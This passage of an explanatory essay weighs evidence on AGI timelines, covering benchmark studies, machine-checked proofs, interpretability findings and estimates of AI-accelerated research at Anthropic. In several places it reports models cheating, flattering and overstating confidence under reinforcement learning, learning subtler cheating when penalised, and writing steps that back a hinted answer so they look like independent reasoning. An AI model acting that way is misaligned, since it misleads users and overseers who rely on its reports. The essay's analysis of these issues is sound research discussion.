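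AI agents themselves might also want to slow down. In *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, frmsaul (2026) thinks it is possible, but far from certain, that an AI would refuse to build a successor because their goals might differ. Human values may be unusually narrow, so that people would reject almost any future that was slightly off. An AI that could accept a wider range of futures would have less reason to fear a successor whose goals differed slightly from its own.

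Whether AI misbehaviour is a social or a technical obstacle depends on what would fix it. Acemoglu thinks companies cause it by using reinforcement learning to optimise for narrow measures such as user approval, task completion and benchmark scores, which teaches models to cheat, flatter and sound too confident. He sees no compelling evidence that models would escape human control if companies trained and monitored them better. He wants companies to use simpler measures and build AI for narrow, well-defined purposes.

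Acemoglu is right that companies choose these measures. But his remedy would mostly avoid the problem by giving up on general systems. AGI would then be late because nobody was trying to build it. A company that still wants AGI needs a way to train a general system that is honest about its work. Christiano says that models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers penalise cheating, and that nobody can yet count on any of the proposed fixes. More time and less competition would help researchers look for a fix, but they would still have to find one. The obstacle is therefore technical, although a company's decision about whether to stop because of it is social.

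### What would show which side is right

Start-ups are a good test of whether old institutions delay the use of AI. A new firm has no departments to reorganise and no managers attached to the old methods. If firms founded around agents soon do the work of established ones with a tenth of the staff, the models are good enough and the older firms are slow to adopt them. If the new firms end up hiring nearly as many people as their competitors, the models are probably the problem. The comparison would have to be within one industry, since a start-up hospital faces the same laws as an old one.

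AI companies are an even better test, because they have the best models and the most reason to use them. According to Zvi, Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, wants the government to obtain reports on how much of the research process is automated. If agents at AI companies still needed close supervision after several years, slow institutions would be a poor explanation for that. If agents did nearly all the research while other industries had barely changed, Kokotajlo would be right that adoption elsewhere is weak evidence of how close AGI is.

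Researchers could test whether restraint delays AGI by comparing the Epoch Capabilities Index with its earlier trend of about 14 points a year. A six-month halt in training across the industry should leave the best models about seven points below that trend. If they stay below it, the halt delayed AGI. If they catch up within a year, companies probably kept developing ideas during the halt and used them as soon as training resumed.

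Erdil's argument implies that the hours staff spend checking each agent's work will stay high or rise as agents take on longer projects, and that companies will repeatedly postpone research they have the chips to run. If checking comes to take little time and the results still hold up when outsiders repeat the experiments, misbehaviour is not much of an obstacle to research. A fall in checking time without that outside confirmation would be harder to interpret, because it would also happen if companies had found Halberstadt's low-effort tricks.

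## What tests show about imitation and ability

Staff have to check an AI agent's work closely when its success on one task is a poor guide to how it will do on the next. People's abilities are usually linked, so someone who can explain a lease can normally spot a bad clause in one. Critics who call machine competence an imitation predict that models will lack this link and will fail on problems unlike those they trained on. Researchers have tested this prediction by altering familiar problems, setting new ones and tracing the calculations inside a network.

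### Altered school mathematics

By 2024 the best models scored over 90% on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems. The problems had been online since 2021, so a model might have done well partly by remembering them. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a study by researchers at Apple, turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most models did worse on the new versions, but the strongest models' scores hardly changed, with GPT-4o losing 0.3 percentage points.

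A second change, adding an irrelevant remark to the problem, lowered scores more. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and the question mentions that five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Several models subtracted those five. Scores fell by up to 65% among the weaker models, and o1-preview, an early model trained to reason, dropped from about 95% to 77%.

Some of the drop with new numbers may only reflect harder arithmetic. The kiwi result is harder to dismiss, though the researchers didn't test people on the same questions. School problems rarely include irrelevant numbers, so some pupils would probably subtract the five too. The study is now mainly of historical interest because its models are more than two years old. But even then, the drop in accuracy varied greatly between models, which counts against the view that a better model of the same kind would be misled just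 as easily.

### Apple's puzzles

Another Apple study, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), tested models on puzzles that can be made harder one step at a time. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a spare peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 127 for seven disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten. The models had to write out every move.

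The models could solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a few disks, but their accuracy collapsed at seven or eight. Beyond that point they also wrote less reasoning, although they had room for more. Telling them the procedure made little difference. The researchers took this as evidence that the models could not reason exactly once a problem grew complex enough.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objected that long lists of moves exceeded what the models could output. The Apple researchers replied that the collapse began at 100 to 200 moves, well within the limit, and that the first mistake came much earlier. With eight disks it typically came around move 40.

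An early mistake does not show that a model lacks the method, however. Suppose a model knows exactly what to do but slips on 1% of moves. Its chance of a perfect solution is

0.99¹²⁷ ≈ 28% for seven disks, 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8% for eight, and 0.99¹⁰²³ ≈ 0.003% for ten.

A model with a 1% chance of error on each move would have an even chance of slipping by move 69. A steady, low error rate therefore produces what looks like a sudden collapse. But it doesn't explain why the models wrote less on harder puzzles, so slips account for only part of the Apple result.

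The *Comment* also reported a preliminary test in which several models wrote a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. They succeeded with very high accuracy and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. But that program appears in many textbooks, so the models may have memorized it. The test shows that they could produce the method, which is useful to anyone who lets them run code, but not that they could have worked it out.

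Another of Apple's puzzles had an error. In River Crossing, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the researchers counted the models' answers as failures. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reran the test with only solvable versions, and models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. In the same study, they still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages. The River Crossing result therefore no longer holds, but the Hanoi result is still evidence that the models of 2025 were unreliable at long, exact procedures without tools.

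### Correct definitions, wrong uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) examines a different kind of failure. An examiner asks a few questions and assumes that a student who answers them correctly understands the rest. This works because people misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways, and a good exam catches most of them. If a model can misunderstand in ways that no person would, it may pass the exam without being able to use the concept.

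In one study, seven models had to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, then recognise examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models defined the concepts correctly about 94% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples. The reported failure rate for recognising examples was 55%, on a scale where 100% means guessing between two options, so the models gave wrong answers a little over a quarter of the time. In one case GPT-4o explained an alternating rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

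Someone who knows what a rhyme is would seldom make GPT-4o's mistake, though people also recite definitions they can't apply. The study is good evidence that a test designed for people can overstate a model's ability. The models it tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so its failure rates may not match those of current systems.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

A model can also score well because its developers trained it on the test, usually by accident, which is called contamination. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for coding, consists of 500 real problems from open-source software. A model has to change the code so that it passes hidden tests. The original fixes are public, on websites where AI developers collect training text.

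In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. Leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that the tests for at least 59.4% of them rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set.

These faults push scores in opposite directions. A programmer who fixed every bug properly might still fail up to 16% of the problems, while a model that had memorized the original fixes could pass them all. A very high score may therefore be weaker evidence of skill than a slightly lower one. This also applies to newer models, because the problems and fixes are still online for them to train on.

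### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 avoids much of this trouble by keeping many of its games private. Each game is an abstract, turn-based puzzle with no instructions. The player has to work out what the controls do and what the goal is, then reach it. People can solve all the games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, reports two different best scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

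The difference comes from the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only its written notes from one request to the next. The Provider Adapter harness used features designed by OpenAI to preserve Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories to fit in the context window.

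| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Memory mattered more than effort for Astra, which did better at its lowest effort setting with preserved reasoning than at its highest without it. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

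The Standard figures are the ones to use for comparing companies or measuring progress. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison is with Astra's Standard score of 62.7%, which is still an enormous gain over Sol. The 99.9% figure is more useful for judging what a customer could get from Astra, since nobody would choose to discard the model's reasoning between moves.

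Astra also learned the games from little experience. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play them, and calculated the median number of actions among those who finished each level. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In its notes, it recorded the rules of each game in a compact shorthand of its own. A system that could only repeat patterns should have needed a lot of trial and error, though critics of AI's sample efficiency can still object that Astra read far more in pre-training than any person does.

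OpenAI might have trained Astra on similar games, in which case the private ones would be less unfamiliar than they look. The games also have fixed rules and a definite goal, and Astra's weights do not change as it learns them. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize had said, before any model came close to a perfect score, that such a score would not prove AGI.

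### New mathematics, checked by machine

A model can't solve an open problem in mathematics by remembering the answer, because no answer is known. Most of the leading results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from earlier ones. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel applies exact logical rules rather than relying on another AI's judgment. Programmers have also written separate versions of the kernel, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others.

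Lean checks the proof of the statement in the file, so people still have to make sure that this statement is the intended one. A Lean proof also does not show that an accompanying paper in English is correct.

The evidence for the 2026 results varies a great deal.

| Result | What has support | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force (OpenAI) | A Lean proof | The Lean proof differs from the paper |
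| 722 manuscripts (OpenAI) | Lean proofs for many of them | About half the results lacked full verification on release |
| Yang–Mills existence (OpenAI) | A Lean proof, whose statement five physicists checked | The written proof was still secret in November |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge with Claude) | A Lean proof, certified by outside experts | Nobody has a full explanation |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force (Buckmaster and Alpöge) | A 79-page paper | In late November a data file needed to check it was missing |

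The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Millennium Prize question is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that a smooth flow can break down. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*, about 10,000 agents found the proof, and another model then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean. The proof includes an outside force on the fluid, which the official problem allows.

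Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prize, said on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled". The institute has not yet formally accepted the proof, which requires two years in print and general agreement among mathematicians, and OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the money. In October a Cambridge team led by Anders Hansen found that the Lean code does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the code still contains a valid solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two proofs. In early December, UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*, relaying the BBC, said that people had not yet verified this result with as much confidence as the Riemann proof. The proof is probably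 right, but its status is still provisional.

The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread, has the best support. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Experts had already vetted the statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, two tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof.

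OpenAI's 722 manuscripts need to be judged one at a time. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that the company withdrew three within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 more. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, citing Retraction Watch, reports that a company representative said about half of the results had gone out without full verification. Experts had not read all the manuscripts, so the low withdrawal rate is weak evidence that the rest are correct.

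### What the proofs reveal about ability

Some of these results rely heavily on earlier human work. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that mathematicians had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next prize problem solved. The Yang–Mills proof, which makes a theory of particle physics mathematically rigorous, extends methods that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. In Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, the physicist Edward Witten guesses that ten people like Balaban would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He thinks the other half of the problem, the mass gap, is "pretty far off" because there is no similar work to build on.

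Witten's guess is a fair test of the milder imitation claim, that models go only slightly beyond what people have written. If a model solves the mass gap soon, that claim will look much weaker. The Riemann proof is already some evidence against it, although Alpöge and Claude shared the work. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem, and Claude then supplied key steps that he does not yet fully understand.

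Published proofs are also a selection of successes. When OpenAI released ten results in August, Willison noticed that it had not said how many other problems its model had failed to solve. OpenAI gave a better idea in October, when it published 372 groups of related results after posing roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. That is about nine groups for every hundred problems. The actual success rate could be higher or lower, since OpenAI left out solutions it thought insignificant and some published proofs may be wrong. But the figures suggest that even a very capable model fails at most of what it attempts. In mathematics those failures do little harm, because a checker rejects the bad proofs.

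Some impressive work in Lean involves no discovery. Claude agents translated the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of code in 11 days. Kevin Buzzard, who had been leading a human effort to do the same, says we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The result does show that agents can keep a huge project consistent when a program catches each error. The Apple study found that earlier models lacked this ability, but those models had no such checker.

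### What happens inside a model

A test score can't show how a model reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic investigated how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model released in 2024, reaches its answers. They built a simplified copy of the network from features, which are patterns of activity that each represent something recognisable, such as a word or a range of numbers. They traced which features influenced which others, then changed some of them in the real model to see whether its output changed as expected.

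When the model added 36 and 59, it used two paths at once. One estimated the total, and the other calculated its last digit, 5, from the final digits 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. This is a real calculation, and it works for sums the model has never seen. But when someone asked the model how it had found the answer, it imitated a schoolbook explanation and described adding the units and carrying the one.

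The researchers also had the model complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Although the model produces one word at a time, it planned the rhyme in advance. The features for "rabbit" became active before the second line began, and the model then wrote towards that word. When the researchers suppressed those features, it wrote a different line that ended in "habit". They had expected it to look for a rhyme only at the end of the line.

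Another case supports the critics. The researchers gave the model a calculation that was too hard for it, along with a hint about the result. The model worked backwards from the hint and wrote out steps that led to the suggested answer. To a reader, these steps would have looked like independent reasoning that confirmed it.

These are selected examples from one model, and the researchers say their method gave a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A larger model may work differently. Still, the experiments show that one network can calculate, plan or bluff depending on the problem, so no single label such as "parrot" or "reasoner" fits everything it does.

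### Whether test results carry over to paid work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on jobs that clients paid freelancers to do, to measure how much of this work AI can take over. It contains 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video, data analysis and game design. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects took professionals over 6,000 hours, an average of at least 25 hours each, and were worth more than $140,000 in total.

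Three human judges compare each agent's result with the professional's and vote on whether a paying client would accept it. Scale Labs, which helped create the index, reports 94.4% agreement among the judges. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent did at least as well as the professional.

| System | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
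| Opus 4.6, with Anthropic's Cowork software | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 16.1% |

The Decoder reported the last three scores in July 2026. The judges could assess only 218 of Fable 5's projects before the US government restricted access to the model. Fable 5 succeeded on about 35 of them, so it would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed all the rest. With so few projects, chance could move the figure by about five points either way. All of these models are older than Astra.

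A model from the same generation as those proving new theorems failed about five in six freelance jobs. This looks like strong support for the imitation claim, but there are other explanations. Many of the projects require drawings, sound or three-dimensional models, which text-trained systems handle badly. When Mazeika and colleagues examined failures by earlier agents, poor quality was the most common fault, but they also found missing parts and files that would not open. An agent that can't properly watch the video it has edited is limited by its perception and tools as well as its judgement.

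Freelance work also differs from mathematics in that no program can verify what the client receives. If models did as well on freelance projects with an automatic check as they do in mathematics, the missing check would explain most of the gap between the two.

Results on text-based work look more favourable. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI's performance on over 6,000 tasks from ordinary jobs, and collected more than 60,000 ratings. They found broad, gradual improvement and little sign of sudden leaps in a few kinds of task. Progress might have been patchier if models gained skills only where developers had collected similar examples. However, the study covered only tasks that a language model could plausibly do, and developers may have broadened their data in every area at once.

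Even a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would leave much of a job untested. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are too well defined and self-contained to represent a whole job. A freelancer also has to find out what the client wants, notice when the brief makes no sense and deal with complaints after delivering the work.

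### Which imitation claims survive

Machine-checked proofs show that models can do more than recombine sentences they have read, and Astra's success at private games makes it unlikely that this is true only in mathematics. At least one model also plans beyond the word it is choosing when it writes verse.

The evidence supports the narrower claim that a fluent answer, a correct definition or a plausible account of how the answer was reached is a weaker sign of ability in a model than in a person. This was clearest in 2024 and 2025, and the size of the problem in the newest models is uncertain. But results on freelance work from 2026 show that skill in one field still doesn't guarantee acceptable work in another, so an employer has to test a model on the job in question.

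Researchers still don't know whether models can succeed only at tasks similar to ones in their training data. Even if developers published that data, researchers would have to agree on what counts as similar. No experiment can settle whether models understand what they are doing until people agree on what understanding requires.

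## Whether AI can speed up AI research enough to remove the obstacles

Even if current models have serious gaps, AI might soon help close them, and most people who expect AGI by 2028 think it will. Those who expect AGI much later think closing the gaps will have to wait for human researchers, new data and more chips. Both sides accept that AI already helps with AI research, but they disagree about whether this help will grow faster than the remaining problems get harder.

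### A model of the feedback loop

Economists have a simple model of how research drives growth, and people who forecast AI use versions of it. Let A be the level of a company's software, meaning how much the company can do with a given number of chips. If it can get the same results from half as many chips, A has doubled. Let R be the research effort. Then

growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra effort helps. It is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, for example, each doubling of A halves the growth that the same effort produces.

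While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does the research, R grows with A, because better software means more or better automated researchers on the same chips. Replacing R with A gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

Growth then speeds up if r = λ/β is above 1. The table shows what happens when λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Effect of each doubling on the growth rate | Time for ten doublings |
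|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | multiplied by 1.15 | about 3 years |
| 1 | none | 5 years |
| 0.8 | multiplied by 0.84 | about 12 years |

A fairly small difference in r changes the time needed for ten doublings, which improve the software about a thousandfold, from three years to twelve. With r at 1.25, doubling times shrink so quickly that the model predicts infinitely good software in just under four years. That is impossible, so r would have to fall at some point, but nobody knows when. AGI would still be possible with r below 1, because software would keep improving and progress could still jump when automated researchers first arrived.

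Past progress gives a rough estimate of r. If software has grown at a steady rate while research effort rose, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty. In that case, r is the number of times software doubled divided by the number of times effort doubled. For example, if software doubled three times, r would be 1.5 if effort doubled twice and 0.75 if effort doubled four times.

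Garicano and Imas find that growing inputs explain much of the recent acceleration. This matters here because the more effort it took to produce the past gains, the lower r is. But budgets are a poor measure of research effort. Some of the money bought larger training runs, which improve a model without new ideas, and some raised the salaries of existing staff.

### When experiments need more chips

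The simple model leaves out the chips that researchers need to test their ideas. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving his own opinion, cites a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research:

speed of research = (researchers' labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

If a company's stock of chips is fixed and only the labour grows with A, this formula implies that r has to exceed 1/0.55, or about 1.8, before growth speeds up. In the example with r at 1.25, growth would now slow down. Each doubling would multiply the growth rate by 0.84, as in the bottom row of the table.

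Erdil's case against runaway software progress depends heavily on such limits on chips and data. One reply is that better software reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If the same test needs half as much next year, a fixed number of chips can run twice as many tests. This helps with ideas that researchers can try on small models, but less with ideas they have to try at full size, because the largest models keep getting larger.

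Companies are also still buying chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples every year, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up research by a factor of 1.6 a year even if researchers don't improve. If computing power grew eightfold and researchers became 3.5 times as productive, research would go about five times as fast, not counting the slowdown as new ideas get harder to find. Erdil's limit is therefore most serious if the supply of chips or electricity stops growing.

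### What METR found inside Anthropic

The most direct measurement comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. A METR team studied the company for eleven weeks. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the team could see test scores for unreleased models, records of training compute, gains from better algorithms, staff numbers, internal surveys and counts of code. It also interviewed about 15 employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

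METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true speedup were 1.3 times or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on that index 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

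That number depends on how one analyses the scores. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable choices give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure are that Anthropic's older scores were too low, or that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

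The estimate also relies on models that outsiders cannot test. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic reported an acceleration of 1.7 when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models. Progress in public models has accelerated much less. On Epoch's own index, the best score rose by about 16 points a year between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, only slightly faster than the earlier trend. Anthropic may have sped up more than the rest of the industry, or public models may lag behind private ones.

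With so few models, it is also hard to tell a lasting change of pace from a single jump. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a user of the forum LessWrong redrew METR's graph and found that the data also fit a jump when the Mythos family arrived, followed by growth at still 1.63 times the old rate. If the jump came from building a larger kind of model, it would not happen again unless Anthropic built an even larger one.

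### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR worked out AI's share of the acceleration that started in late 2025 largely by ruling out other causes. It showed most clearly that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* lists the other possible causes as a wave of hiring, a new source of data and a research breakthrough. These may have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they explain why it has lasted.

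METR guesses that AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration. If that is right and Anthropic's pace has risen from 1 to 2, its pace without AI would be about 1.2. The figure is very uncertain, because reasoning by elimination requires identifying every cause and measuring each one well.

Staff gave a much higher estimate in informal polls, where users of the best internal model said they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express. METR gave these answers little weight because people filled in the polls with little thought, and because one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Kwa recalls an earlier METR experiment in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Those programmers had less practice with AI and far weaker models, but the result shows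 how badly people can judge their own speed.

In February, Anthropic used a survey of its staff to help argue that Opus 4.6 could not automate research. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in a May review, but found that the survey was too small and badly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

The biggest weakness of the November assessment is that readers can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. Publishing them might not have settled the matter, because METR says much of the hidden evidence has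 several plausible interpretations.

METR took no payment for the work but received free use of Anthropic's models. It disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. None of this suggests that METR's numbers are wrong, but a second assessment by people with the same access would be very valuable.

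### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated" progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company crosses it when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two. The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. According to KSL, METR said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that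 the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In a filing for its stock-market listing a few months later, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks the company had already crossed it. The difference between a 1.97-fold and a 2.03-fold speed-up affects which precautions Anthropic has promised to take, but makes no difference to a forecast. The rise in the estimates during the year matters more, since in April the company had called the speed-up "well short" of a doubling.

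### What a doubled pace says about the loop

Cotra adds that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A doubling of the pace of research does not show that the acceleration will compound. If a company's AI contributes nothing to research one year and as much as all its human staff the next, total research effort doubles. With λ at 1, the pace doubles too, whatever the value of r. But if r is below 1 and the company then hands all the research to AI, growth will gradually slow as ideas get harder to find.

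To tell the two cases apart, researchers would have to track the pace as models keep improving. If it rises from two times the old rate to three and then five while the supply of chips grows as before, the loop is probably strong enough to sustain itself. If it levels off near twice the old rate, AI has given research a large but limited boost. In November 2026 there was only one year of faster growth to study, too little to tell which case was right.

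METR looked for signs that progress would soon slow down and found no clear evidence that algorithms, data, or chips for training and experiments would become a serious bottleneck within 12 months. But it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times as it learned more, and it is not confident in this finding. A skeptic can reasonably accept the finding and still expect a bottleneck in the second or third year.

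### From more code to more research

Another estimate of the speed-up starts with the amount of code people write. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa asks how much more research this represents.

He assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI has not helped with the rest of the job. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's output is then the square root of code times the square root of everything else, so it has risen by a factor of

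√8 ≈ 2.8

Greenblatt's formula turns this into a smaller gain for the company, because the extra labour has to share the same chips:

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

This is fairly close to METR's estimate, and Kwa made it four months earlier using a different method. But he gives several reasons why eight times the code may not be eight times as useful. AI may take more lines to do the same thing. If it writes 1.8 times as many, the real increase is 4.4-fold and the gain for the company falls to about 1.5. People also use AI for what the economist Tom Cunningham calls "Cadillac tasks", programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool at METR that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on each other.

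Kwa's calculation also counts against one version of the bottleneck argument, in which coding and other work must rise in exact proportion. Even instant coding would free only half of a researcher's day, so both kinds of work could at most double, and an eightfold increase in useful code would be impossible. Some of the new code must therefore replace other work or be worth less than the old code. This doesn't answer Erdil, whose limit concerns chips and data, but it suggests that a slow part of a researcher's job need not hold back everything else.

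### How much research AI does alone

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. By its account, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. In a guest post on Noahpinion, Naam notes that Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the tasks but completed none of them fully on its own.

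Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from these data, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to automating it by the end of that year. The rise has been extremely fast, but the share of tasks is a poor guide to how much faster research goes overall. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and gave no help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the gain would therefore come from automating the last few tasks, which are likely to be the hardest.

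OpenAI's data on its own researchers' tasks are less impressive. Models succeeded without human help on 86% of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, and the success rate in July 2026 was no higher than the overall rate for January through July. Naam thinks an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes is far too short for a system that would have to complete research tasks lasting weeks or months, one after another.

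These numbers are consistent with a doubled pace at Anthropic. METR heard that AI speeds up research there mainly by assisting people, and a model that fails one short task in seven can still be a very useful assistant. METR also found that AI could not yet make very significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, though researchers described early signs that it might become able to. The forecasts of full automation in 2027 depend on that change, so a flat success rate at OpenAI is a bigger problem for those forecasts than for METR's estimate.

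### Naam on the strength of the loop

Naam estimates that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong as it is now to sustain itself, and stronger still to run away. He distinguishes several stages of self-improvement. AI already makes human researchers more productive, and powerful models can train and improve smaller ones. He expects AI systems to eventually improve themselves with no human help, but he thinks that even they would face diminishing returns without a major conceptual breakthrough.

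How reassuring this is depends on why the loop is weak. A gap of 5 to 10 times is only about two to three doublings. If the loop is weak because AI still does a small part of the research, automation could close much of the gap within a few years, as the steep rise in Anthropic's index suggests. If it is weak because ideas quickly become harder to find, handing the remaining work to AI would not be enough to close the gap.

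The OpenAI success rates support only the first explanation, since they show that people still have to help. Naam's forecast also depends on the second. Garicano and Imas's result gives the second some support, but r is still too uncertain to tell whether it is above or below 1. Naam himself says that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI, that he could be doing the same, and that everyone needs better data.

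He also accepts that AI will be superhuman in formal mathematics and other fields where a program can generate unlimited practice problems and check the answers. Some AI research meets this condition, such as making a program run faster on a given chip. Choosing which large experiment should get a month of a company's chips doesn't meet it, because the company can run only a few and never finds out what the others would have shown.

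### Whether new data is the bottleneck

More researchers may not help much if the missing abilities depend on information nobody has collected. Both sides can cite the study Patel funded, in which better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better network designs did.

Patel treats the filtering and text generation behind those gains as another research task to automate. A doubter can reply that better model designs, which one imagines thousands of automated researchers discovering, turned out to matter less than training data. Filters can also only select from what people have already written, so once a developer has removed the junk, a better filter adds little.

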